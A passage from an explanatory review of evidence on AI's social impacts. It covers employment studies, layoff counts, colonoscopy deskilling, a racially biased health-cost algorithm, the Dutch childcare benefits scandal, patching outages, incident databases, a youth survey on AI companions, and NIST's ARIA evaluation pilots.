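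Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had an average effect close to zero on pay and hours, and they could rule out effects above 2%. Chatbot users earned more than non-users, by about 9% where the employer encouraged use and 4% where it didn't, but records show that the same people already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Humlum and Vestergaard subtracted these earlier differences. A researcher with only a 2024 survey might have attributed the whole gap to chatbots.

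They also found that jobs for young people had declined in several exposed occupations, as in the US, but the decline was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Young workers' share of employment in the exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbot use, and the data are consistent with a fall of at most a third of a point at those workplaces. Multiplying the two gives 0.14 points, so employers' adoption of chatbots could explain less than a quarter of the decline.

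Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that something other than firms' use of AI drove most of the decline in young people's employment, perhaps the wider economy, or employers who stopped hiring in expectation of AI. They argue that workplaces have so far absorbed chatbots by rearranging tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that comparisons between adopters and non-adopters also have problems, because firms choose whether to adopt, researchers measure adoption poorly, and a firm may react to AI before it uses any. If firms stopped hiring in expectation of AI, that would still be an effect of AI on young people, but it would not show up as a difference between adopters and other firms.

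A comparison of adopters with non-adopters leaves out any effect shared by both groups, a form of interference that economists call the *missing intercept*. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that it must be small here, because adopters can affect workers at other firms only by changing their own hiring or pay, and they have changed neither. They add that 99.5% of non-users reported no effect on their earnings. That survey went only to people who already had jobs in the 11 occupations, so it missed graduates who hadn't been hired.

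The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Danish evidence makes it unlikely that employers' own use of chatbots explains much of the decline in young people's jobs up to the end of 2024. The American records cover another 18 months, for which there is no comparable Danish result. During that time, models became far more capable and the gap between the most and least exposed fifths grew from about 13 points to about 20.

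### Counting layoffs

News reports often rely on a simpler number. Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The count needs no comparison group because it uses the cause each company gave.

The layoff count leaves out jobs that companies never advertised and teams that shrank as people left. If AI mainly reduces hiring, as the payroll records suggest, the count misses most of the effect. In June 2026, Goldman's own model put AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects, while the layoff count averages about 5,000 a month.

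The count can also be too high. Companies may name AI when they are cutting costs for other reasons, or cut staff to pay for AI that doesn't yet do the work. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas keeps a similar count, said in April that the money for those roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs. His firm recorded 38,579 AI-related cuts in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. AI's effect on employment probably didn't shrink by 97% in five months, but a few large announcements, or a change in the reasons executives give, could change the count that much.

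Goldman also estimates that construction employment connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend. Subtracting one number from the other wouldn't give AI's net effect, because the first counts announcements and the second measures a departure from a trend. The construction jobs are also temporary, and they mostly go to people who did not lose office jobs.

### Doctors' skills after AI arrives

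People may lose a skill when they rely on a machine to do the work for them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined what happened when doctors who had begun using such software worked without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the study's design.

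Researchers examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI software, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The confidence interval for this six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

This before-and-after comparison lacks the second difference in difference-in-differences, which is the change over the same period among doctors who never received the software. Without it, the fall in detection might reflect the season, a trend already under way, or a change in which patients had colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors and still found lower detection, with an odds ratio of 0.69 (the odds of finding an adenoma afterwards divided by the odds before, so 1 would mean no change). But they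 could adjust only for factors the hospitals had recorded.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that correlates with adenoma detection.

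| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was gone. For experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.12. That range excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69, but the Polish margin of error runs from 0.53 to 0.89. If the two measures are roughly comparable, a true value between 0.76 and 0.89 would fit both studies and would mean a real loss of skill, though smaller than the Polish study estimated.

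The Norwegian data also help to judge one of the Polish study's weak points. Polyps were found in 56% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, and in 30% of patients with symptoms. More than a fifth of all patients would have to move from the first group to the second to lower detection by six points, so a small change in the mix would not be enough, at least on this characteristic.

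The Norwegian study also has limits. Its experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. Inexperienced doctors normally improve with practice, which could mask any loss, although Pedersen and colleagues found no significant effect of time. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Like the Polish study, this one had no group that worked without AI throughout.

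The consequences for patients depend on how often doctors work without the software. A hospital that always uses it may see no harm until it fails.

### When nearly everyone uses AI

All these methods need people whom AI hasn't reached, and such people are becoming rare. In the Danish survey, 93% of workers had used chatbots at workplaces that encouraged their use, provided a chatbot and offered training. At workplaces that did none of this, about 40% had. Suppose chatbots cut every user's hours by 10% and affected nobody else. Hours would fall by 9.3% at the first kind of workplace and 4% at the second, so a comparison would show a gap of only 5.3 percentage points. If use at the second kind rose to 90%, the gap would shrink to 0.3 points, even though the effect on each user was still 10%.

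Researchers can compare groups that use AI heavily with groups that use it lightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared US states and found that young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen furthest, by about 19%, in the states where people used Claude most. But states with heavy use also differ from other states in many other ways, including their industries. The years before ChatGPT also become a less useful baseline as time passes and other things change.

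### Who holds the data

A study like that of Sharma and colleagues uses a developer's own logs, so only the developer can run it. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and nobody outside the company can check the 0.076% figure against the conversations. The team published its prompts and rating scales so that other developers can repeat the work. Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, the team studied trends over a year using conversations that users had rated, which are not typical.

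ADP also restricts its payroll data by removing the names of client firms, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't tell which firms adopted AI. They partly get around this by using Anthropic's published statistics on how people in each occupation use Claude. Such totals let outsiders study questions the developer hasn't chosen, but they cover only one company's users and can't be traced to individual workers.

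To learn what happened to people after a worrying conversation, researchers would have to link chat logs to medical or employment records. Denmark's statistics office already links surveys to tax data under strict rules. But chat logs are more sensitive than tax data, and *CLIOPATRA* studies how to extract private information even from Clio's summaries.

### Which model is responsible?

Even with all the data they wanted, researchers who found a harm might be unable to say which model caused it. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential in user-rated conversations rose during 2025, most sharply around June, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may not be the cause despite this timing, because the rise took months and a change in the model's behaviour should have had an effect at once. More vulnerable people may have started to use Claude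 or to rate it, and existing users may have come to trust it with more personal matters. Subjects such as relationships also became more common, but that doesn't explain the whole trend, because the rates rose within the riskiest subjects too.

A developer could isolate a new model's immediate effect on conversations by giving the model to a random half of its users some weeks before the rest. This would not measure the effect of the trust that users had built up with earlier versions.

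Even this would not be enough for employment. The Danish workers used chatbots from several companies, and the American measure of exposure covers language models in general. An employer that hires fewer juniors is usually responding to what AI as a whole can do, and could switch products if one disappeared. Similar models may also reject the same job applicant at every firm. In both cases, removing any one model might change nothing, even though the models together caused the harm.

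## Case investigations, incident records and surveys

Investigators of a single case start with people who were harmed and trace the causes. They can read internal files, question officials and follow a model's output through an institution, which is hard to do with payroll records or chat logs. Two of the best-documented cases involve prediction models much simpler than a chatbot.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

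Many US hospitals offer patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. This help is expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need it most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year.

Outsiders can rarely examine the algorithm that scores patients, but for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had access to the scores, the data behind them and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. All were patients of one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Those with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. Other patients above the 55th percentile were referred to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

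The researchers compared Black and White patients who had the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than White patients to get the same help.

The disparity arose because the software predicted how much a patient would cost, and hospitals treated that prediction as a measure of need. It did not use race as an input. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the difficulty of getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. A model that predicted cost accurately would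 therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

The industry judged such software by how well it predicted cost, a test that would have missed the bias. In the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so the software predicted cost about equally well for both groups. The bias appears only when someone compares the scores with how ill the patients were, which the manufacturer had the data to do.

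To see how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs found in its top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions found in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
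| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, but made the model worse at finding expensive patients.

The paper's abstract gives a larger figure: removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which aren't known in advance, so a hospital couldn't expect to reach 46.5% by retraining the software.

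The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it then tried a target that combined health with cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors knew the patients and had a say in who enrolled, so they could have corrected the scores, but they corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health among them.

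The paper did not name the product, but New York's regulators identified it as Impact Pro in an October 2019 letter to UnitedHealth Group, quoted in Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. The regulators told the company to show that the software was not discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth defended the product, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019).

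Researchers have since used the case to develop better tests. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that identified cost as a biased target from the records of only 1,024 patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) shows that when the target is only a stand-in for real need, adding an input can make a model better at predicting the stand-in but worse at predicting the need.

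The evidence doesn't show how many patients became sicker because of the software. The study measured who qualified for help and relied on earlier research for the claim that the help works. The evidence also doesn't show whom the hospital would have chosen without software. Doctors working from memory might have chosen more fairly or less fairly.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Choosing a better target removed most of the bias in the American software, but changing a model could not have prevented most of the damage in the Netherlands. Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority sets the final amount after the year ends. Over more than a decade, it wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or made them repay far more than their mistakes justified.

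From the start, the law strictly tied the benefit to childcare costs that parents had actually paid, including their own contribution. The tax authority treated this requirement as all or nothing. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year and the benefit covers 90%, or €10,800. If a parent could prove payments of only €11,500, they would owe €450 under a proportional reading, but the authority made them repay the whole €10,800.

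In 2013, Dutch media reported that a Bulgarian gang had obtained benefits by fraud, and politicians demanded tougher checks. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes how the tax authority began using a model that scored benefit applications for the risk that they were wrong. The model was trained on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the system did not show them why it had selected a family.

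The authority's administrative practices added to the harm. A separate anti-fraud team investigated childminding agencies. In 2014 the authority stopped payments to more than 200 families who used one agency in Eindhoven, without first establishing that each had done anything wrong. Officials asked parents for more evidence without explaining what was missing. They also denied ordinary repayment plans to parents they had labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence.

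Parents could appeal, but the tax authority was slow to answer objections and did not always give the courts complete files. Until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing reading, so a parent with a small gap in the paperwork could lose even after a full hearing. In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law and criticised parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021.

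An evaluator could have caught the model's use of nationality just by changing the nationality on a set of applications and comparing the scores. The tax authority ended this use in October 2018, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that it had been unlawful and discriminatory.

A test of the model's accuracy might still have been reassuring. If officials count a missing receipt as an incorrect application, a model that is good at finding missing receipts will score well. Suppose that it flags 1,000 families, and 300 of them have the €500 gap described above. With the same model and the same error rate, the authority demands €3.24 million from those 300 families under the all-or-nothing rule and €135,000 under a proportional rule. Removing nationality from the model would have changed which families the officials examined, but not what happened to a family once they found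 a gap. It also would not have helped the parents in Eindhoven, who came under suspicion because of their childminding agency.

Investigators therefore can't attribute a fixed share of the damage to the model. Even the damage from the scandal as a whole is hard to establish. Child-protection services took many children of affected parents into care, and critics blamed the tax authority. When Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar families in 2022, it found no sign that the scandal had made child-protection measures more likely. Because the comparison measured averages, the debts may still have been the deciding factor in some families' cases.

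The Council of State has abandoned the all-or-nothing reading, and the government has promised each recognised victim at least €30,000. By 2025 it had recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims. A second parliamentary inquiry warned in 2024 that similar scandals could happen again because the underlying problems in lawmaking, administration and the courts remained.

### Outages caused by hurried repairs

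AI can also contribute to harm in an organisation that isn't using it for the task that fails. In the autumn of 2026, AI helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used to run websites around the world. Organisations hurried to install fixes before attackers could exploit the flaws. Installing a fix can itself stop a system from working, and *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that installing the fixes caused some limited outages and delays.

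The most prominent example is the US National Security Agency (NSA), whose internal network for classified communication went offline on 17 November. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up". The NSA said only that the outage happened during "scheduled routine maintenance". Both statements may be true, since maintenance can include patching, but the connection with AI depends on Clayton's account.

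Several other large organisations had outages in the same week.

| Date in November | Organisation | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix that the company began installing in the summer, and a failure during a server upgrade |
| 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network, which grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours |
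| 16 | United Airlines | A system outage |
| 16 | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware systems |
| 17 | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 | Marriott | A technical issue |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. (Someone did break into an unclassified CIA system, but that was a separate incident.) Microsoft also said that AI did not cause its outage, but it did not explain what its network fix was for. The fix came months before the PHP alert, so it cannot have been a response to that alert, but it may have corrected some other security flaw. The remaining organisations' public explanations do not show whether security patches played a role.

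The timing alone is weak evidence of a common cause. If outages this newsworthy happened at random, averaging two a week, about one year in five would include a calendar week with seven or more. Reporters also notice more outages once they are looking for them. A sign-in problem at a hotel chain might have received little attention in an ordinary week.

Even if Clayton is right about the NSA, the outage is only part of the effect of using AI to find flaws. Without AI, researchers might have found the same flaws later and installed the patches more calmly, or attackers might have found them first. A full estimate would have to subtract the break-ins that the patches prevented, which are hard to count because they never happened.

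### How incident databases work

An outage caused by patching is also hard to place in a record of harm from AI, because no AI system malfunctioned. The best-known public record is the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020. It defines an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Members of the public and specialists submit reports, many of them news articles. Editors decide whether each report describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one, so a single incident can have many reports. The database includes a news story about the American health algorithm and the New York regulators' letter.

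Other organisations then sort these reports into categories so that researchers can count them. The MIT AI Incident Tracker does this with a language model. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, the model uses the reports on each incident to rate the severity of 13 types of harm on five levels, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Ten types come from a classification by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. The tracker's team added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

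The team states that the language model's ratings match the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts' ratings match each other. That is a reasonable standard for coding, but even a perfect coder can only rate what the reports contain. A "negligible" rating covers both minor harm and cases with no reported harm of that type. One incident can count under several types of harm, so the totals for each type add up to more than the number of incidents.

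MIT notes that the scale does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as labour displacement. The scale rates one incident at a time, and a company that hires two fewer graduates or an author who sends one more AI-assisted paper to STOC has not produced an incident. Better coding of incidents wouldn't help, because these events never enter the database. Even if they were all submitted, each would probably be rated "negligible", and the scale has no way to add a million such ratings together.

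### What the record leaves out

Harm from AI reaches the database only if someone notices it, connects it with AI and makes it public, and someone else submits a report. Each step makes some kinds of harm more likely to be recorded than others. A user who receives a shocking reply from a chatbot can post a screenshot within minutes, but a rejected job applicant seldom learns that software made the decision, let alone that it made a mistake.

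Uneven press coverage can greatly distort an incident database. Suppose that in one year chatbots threaten users 100 times, and journalists report 30 of these cases. Suppose also that hiring software wrongly rejects 100,000 applicants, and journalists report 10 of those. If volunteers submit every reported case, the database will contain three times as many threats as wrongful rejections, although the rejections were a thousand times as common.

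Trends are no easier to interpret. If journalists became twice as likely to report both kinds of harm the next year, the number of recorded incidents would double even if nothing else changed. Wider use of AI can also raise the number, even if each use is no riskier. An aviation regulator can divide accidents by flights to get a rate, but the incident database has no comparable count of how often people use AI systems. MIT warns that voluntary reporting causes sampling bias, and it treats patterns in the data only as leads for further study.

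The health algorithm shows both the value of the record and its gaps. The software was scoring patients in 2013, but the press reported the bias only in 2019, after researchers gained access to one hospital's data. Similar products that nobody studied would be missing from the database. The database also counts the case as one incident, the same as a single embarrassing reply from a chatbot, although software of this type affected millions of patients.

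Incident records are useful for showing that a harm can happen and suggesting what to investigate. Three unrelated reports of the same failure may justify a study long before anyone can estimate how often it occurs. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence that a harm isn't happening, particularly if its victims can't see it.

### A survey of young people and AI companions

Surveys can reach people whose experiences would never make the news, and they include people who came to no harm. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between 28 May and 21 August 2026. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026) gives the number of respondents as 15,925, while some reports give "more than 16,000". Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports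 that 82% of respondents had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion.

These percentages are less certain than the size of the survey suggests. In two countries, interviewers met respondents in person, and each member of the population had a known chance of being selected. In the other 14, Gallup used online samples without that property. Such samples may include too many people who spend a lot of time online, and these people may also be more likely to use AI. Recruiting more respondents in the same way would not correct the error.

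The word "companion" also covers very different relationships. Almost half of the Australians with AI companions rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of users in Poland. The gap may reflect differences in the chatbots or in what young people in each country expect from a friend.

Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the researchers state that their findings can't show whether this use makes people lonely or lonely people are more likely to turn to AI. Headlines can easily turn the result into a claim that chatbots make people lonely.

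| | Lonely | Not lonely |
|---|---|---|
| Use an AI companion | 150 | 180 |
| Do not use one | 150 | 520 |

In this group, 45% of chatbot users are lonely, compared with 22% of non-users. The 300 lonely people may already have been lonely, and about twice as likely as others to try a chatbot. In that case, taking the chatbots away would leave all 300 as lonely as before. Alternatively, only 224 people may have been lonely at first, with lonely and contented people equally likely to take up chatbots, and the chatbots may then have made another 76 lonely. A survey carried out at one time would get the same answers in both cases.

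A third factor could also cause both loneliness and chatbot use. In the Gallup study, young people's ratings of their lives were most strongly associated with household finances, safety at home and their relationship with a parent or other caregiver. Those who fared well on all three rated their lives 3.4 points higher on a 10-point scale than those who fared badly on all three. Someone who feels unsafe at home may be lonelier and have more reason to confide in a chatbot.

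Researchers can adjust for such circumstances if the survey covered them, but, as with education in the American payroll data, an adjustment can also remove part of a real effect. For example, if chatbots make people lonely by taking time away from friends, adjusting for friendships would remove some of that effect. Surveying the same people again would show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first, but a worsening home life could still cause first one and then the other. Trials of AI companions avoid this problem by assigning chatbots at random, but so far they have lasted only a few weeks.

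The survey suggests that most young people who use AI companions also have a close friend they see in person. In the median country, 93% of respondents had such a friend. If 33% use an AI companion and only 7% lack such a friend, at least 26 of every 33 companion users must have one. This calculation is rough because national figures vary. It also doesn't show whether those users see their friends less often than they would without the chatbot. Gault quotes the researchers' caution that the patterns do not establish whether AI companionship adds to human relationships or replaces them.

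## What evaluators test in practice, and trials in the field

Most evaluators of generative AI test the model and don't study the people who use it. In October 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind gathered every safety evaluation of generative systems they knew of. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reported that 85.6% of these evaluations addressed the capability layer, 9.1% the human interaction layer and 5.3% the systemic impact layer.

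In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) extended the review by systematically searching academic databases, policy organisations' websites and developers' technical reports. They found more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and mid-December 2023, most of which again covered only the model. Studies of people or society were more common for harms to human autonomy, the economy and the environment, but these areas had few evaluations of any kind.

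Even well-covered areas had large gaps. Of 95 evaluations of stereotyping and toxic content, 23% measured bias by how strongly a model associates men and women with particular jobs. Rauh and colleagues trace this approach to Winogender and WinoBias, two tests designed to check whether software could work out whom a pronoun refers to. Other researchers reused the tests as general measures of bias in language models, then applied the idea to image generators. A developer can therefore report a bias score without testing for bias about age, disability or religion.

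Rauh and colleagues suggest several reasons why evaluators focus on models. Benchmarks are familiar to AI researchers, and developers publish benchmark results when they announce a model. Outsiders can also send questions to a commercial model through its API, but they usually can't inspect its training data or filters.

These reviews count published evaluations, which is only a rough measure of effort. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model within days, while a study of a labour market may take years, so benchmarks would outnumber such studies even if funders spent equally on both. The percentages also predate most of the trials and payroll studies described in earlier sections, which appeared in 2025 and 2026, as did many new benchmarks.

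### What developers report

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined what developers disclose about their own models. They collected 186 reports that developers had issued with new models, and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored how much detail each source gave on seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. The scale runs from 0 to 3:

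- 0 means that the source reports no evaluation.
- 1 means a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for a problem.
- 2 means a concrete result with little explanation of the method.
- 3 means enough detail for a reader to understand the result and put it in context.

First-party evaluations, by a model's own developer, averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The 0.77 seems to include evaluations that developers published after release, because the quarterly averages for the 186 release reports work out at about 0.56 overall. (Release reports from academic developers also happen to average 0.77. Those from companies and non-profits average 0.56, and those from government bodies 0.36.)

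Part of the gap comes from how the team found its sources. The team included developers' release reports whether or not they mentioned a topic, but it searched for third-party papers on each topic and kept only those that had passed peer review. A developer that covers two of the seven topics in full detail and ignores the rest would average 0.86, while an independent paper that covers only bias, equally well, would score 3 on that one topic. The two averages therefore don't show that outsiders do better work on a given topic, though few first-party reports reached the top score on any topic.

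The release reports have also become less detailed. The yearly figures below combine the paper's quarterly averages.

| Year of release | Models | Bias | Environmental costs | Sensitive content | All seven topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.71 | 1.12 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.42 |

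A change in the mix of developers releasing models could produce such a decline even if none of them disclosed less than before. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta reported bias evaluations in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. Google's and Anthropic's reports showed similar trends. The average for bias did not fall steadily. It rose to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, though only 11 models came out in that quarter.

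### Developers' incentives

A company can evaluate a model and keep the result to itself, so a missing result doesn't prove that nobody ran the test. To find out why developers publish so little, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025. One interviewee from a company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person described bias as "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies reported nothing so that they wouldn't look bad.

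The same explanation applies to sensitive content. Interviewees said that companies test for it intensively because offensive output embarrasses the company that sells the model. Of the seven topics, it was the most consistently reported.

Reputation is only one reason for the gaps. Interviewees also complained of too few research staff and a lack of good methods, particularly for privacy and working conditions. Environmental impact is different, because developers used to report it. Meta averaged 2.75 on that topic, the highest score on any topic among the 16 developers in the paper's comparison, while Anthropic and Mistral scored zero. The full footprint is still hard to measure. One interviewee said that the effect of a given amount of computing depends on where the data centre is, and that some suppliers won't disclose even its postal code.

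Ten interviews, mostly from Europe and North America, can reveal motives but not how common they are. The interviews are consistent with the reports, which disclose least about topics that could bring bad publicity or that nobody knows how to measure.

Outside evaluators can fill some of these gaps by testing a public model for bias themselves, but they can't work out from its answers how much electricity its training used or what its data labellers earned. Only 8% of first-party reports included anything about labelling and moderation work, and third parties had published almost nothing on it. Outside evaluators also concentrate on popular models, mainly from the United States and China.

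### What the scores leave out

A developer scores 3 for describing a test fully, even if the test is poor. For example, a detailed account of results on StereoSet could earn full marks despite the benchmark's weak construct validity. Reuel and colleagues chose to establish first what developers disclose, because nobody can judge the quality of an evaluation without knowing how it was done.

They also left out effects on people and society, because these depend on how and where a model is deployed. Trust, inequality and job losses therefore don't count toward the scores. Neither Anthropic's study of disempowerment in Claude conversations nor OpenAI's loneliness trial with MIT would have raised the company's score. The low averages are for properties that a developer can often assess before anyone uses the model, which should be easier than measuring effects on people and society.

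Rismani and colleagues reviewed measures from 257 papers and found none where researchers had measured one component, such as the model or its training data, and empirically traced the result to harm that users experienced. One typical measure, the HONEST score, is the proportion of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. It doesn't cover who read the completions or how those readers were affected.

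About a quarter of the measures concerned harm to society, but all of these dealt with the environment or with whether people can understand and obtain information. None covered culture, politics or the wider economy. Only 26.9% of all the measures came with a stated criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those papers discussed what threshold would be appropriate. Without a threshold, developers have no agreed point at which to act when a score gets worse. The review covers computing research, and its database search ended in August 2023, so it misses recent work and studies by economists or psychologists.

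### Field tests at NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops measurement methods, has tried to include people in its evaluations of AI. Its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, which began in 2024, tests each application in three ways. In *model testing*, evaluators send it a fixed set of prompts. In *red teaming*, people try to make the application break its rules. In *field testing*, people use it for an ordinary purpose and then describe the experience.

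NIST's *AI Evaluations*, an overview from May 2024, envisaged several thousand field testers taking part over several sessions, under test or control conditions. The pilot was more modest. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report that five organisations submitted seven applications, which testers used in three scenarios:

- In *TV Spoilers*, a tester asks about a series without wanting to learn how it ends. Spoilers stand in for information that an application should withhold, such as private data or dangerous instructions.
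- In *Meal Planner*, a tester asks for recipes that respect a diet or an allergy. This represents the risks of personalised advice.
- In *Pathfinder*, a tester plans a trip. Invented landmarks and impossible routes represent false statements made with confidence.

Field testers could exchange as many messages with the application as they liked. They then rated its accuracy and trustworthiness, among other things, and said how likely they were to watch the series, cook the meal or take the trip. Specialists separately annotated 508 conversations from the pilot.

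NIST (2025) combined the annotations and ratings into an index from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. It published three examples, each for a different application.

| Application and scenario | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

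NIST warns against comparing the applications because each did a different task. Within each row, though, the type of test made a large difference. Application B's risk score was highest when ordinary people used it, and about half that on the fixed prompts. Application C did worst on the fixed prompts. For the meal scenario, these were eight requests about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including one for food that was "the more raw, the better". Few real cooks would ask for that, which may be why Application C did better in the field test. The three kinds of test also used partly different questions, so some of the variation may come from the scoring.

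In all three examples, the overall score is the worst of the three results. This is a cautious way to find faults, but a handful of unusual prompts can determine the score of an application that ordinary users find acceptable.

The annotators also had trouble deciding when an application had broken its rules. In 964 initial judgements, they recorded a violation in 185, no violation in 445, and no clear verdict in 334. Violations made up 29% of the clear verdicts, and 18% (49 of 267) in a smaller set that NIST calls "calibrated". Neither figure is an estimate of how often the applications fail in ordinary use, since some testers were trying to make them fail.

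ARIA's field tests evaluate how people interact with AI in simulated settings. People answered a questionnaire about whether they would cook the meal, but the pilot did not establish whether anyone cooked it or had an allergic reaction. A conversation about a television series also can't show how AI affects employment or the news. The case for the tests is that they can catch problems that benchmark designers didn't foresee. Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division responsible for ARIA, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that human testers can reveal positive and negative effects "not known ahead of time".

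In September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations. In August it had released a draft of a more general guide, the TEVV-Athlon framework, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations. NIST also started a testing programme in July, but it measures models' performance on data they haven't seen before. Its first tasks are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). None of this commits NIST to the large field tests it first described.

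### The proposal in "Reality Check"

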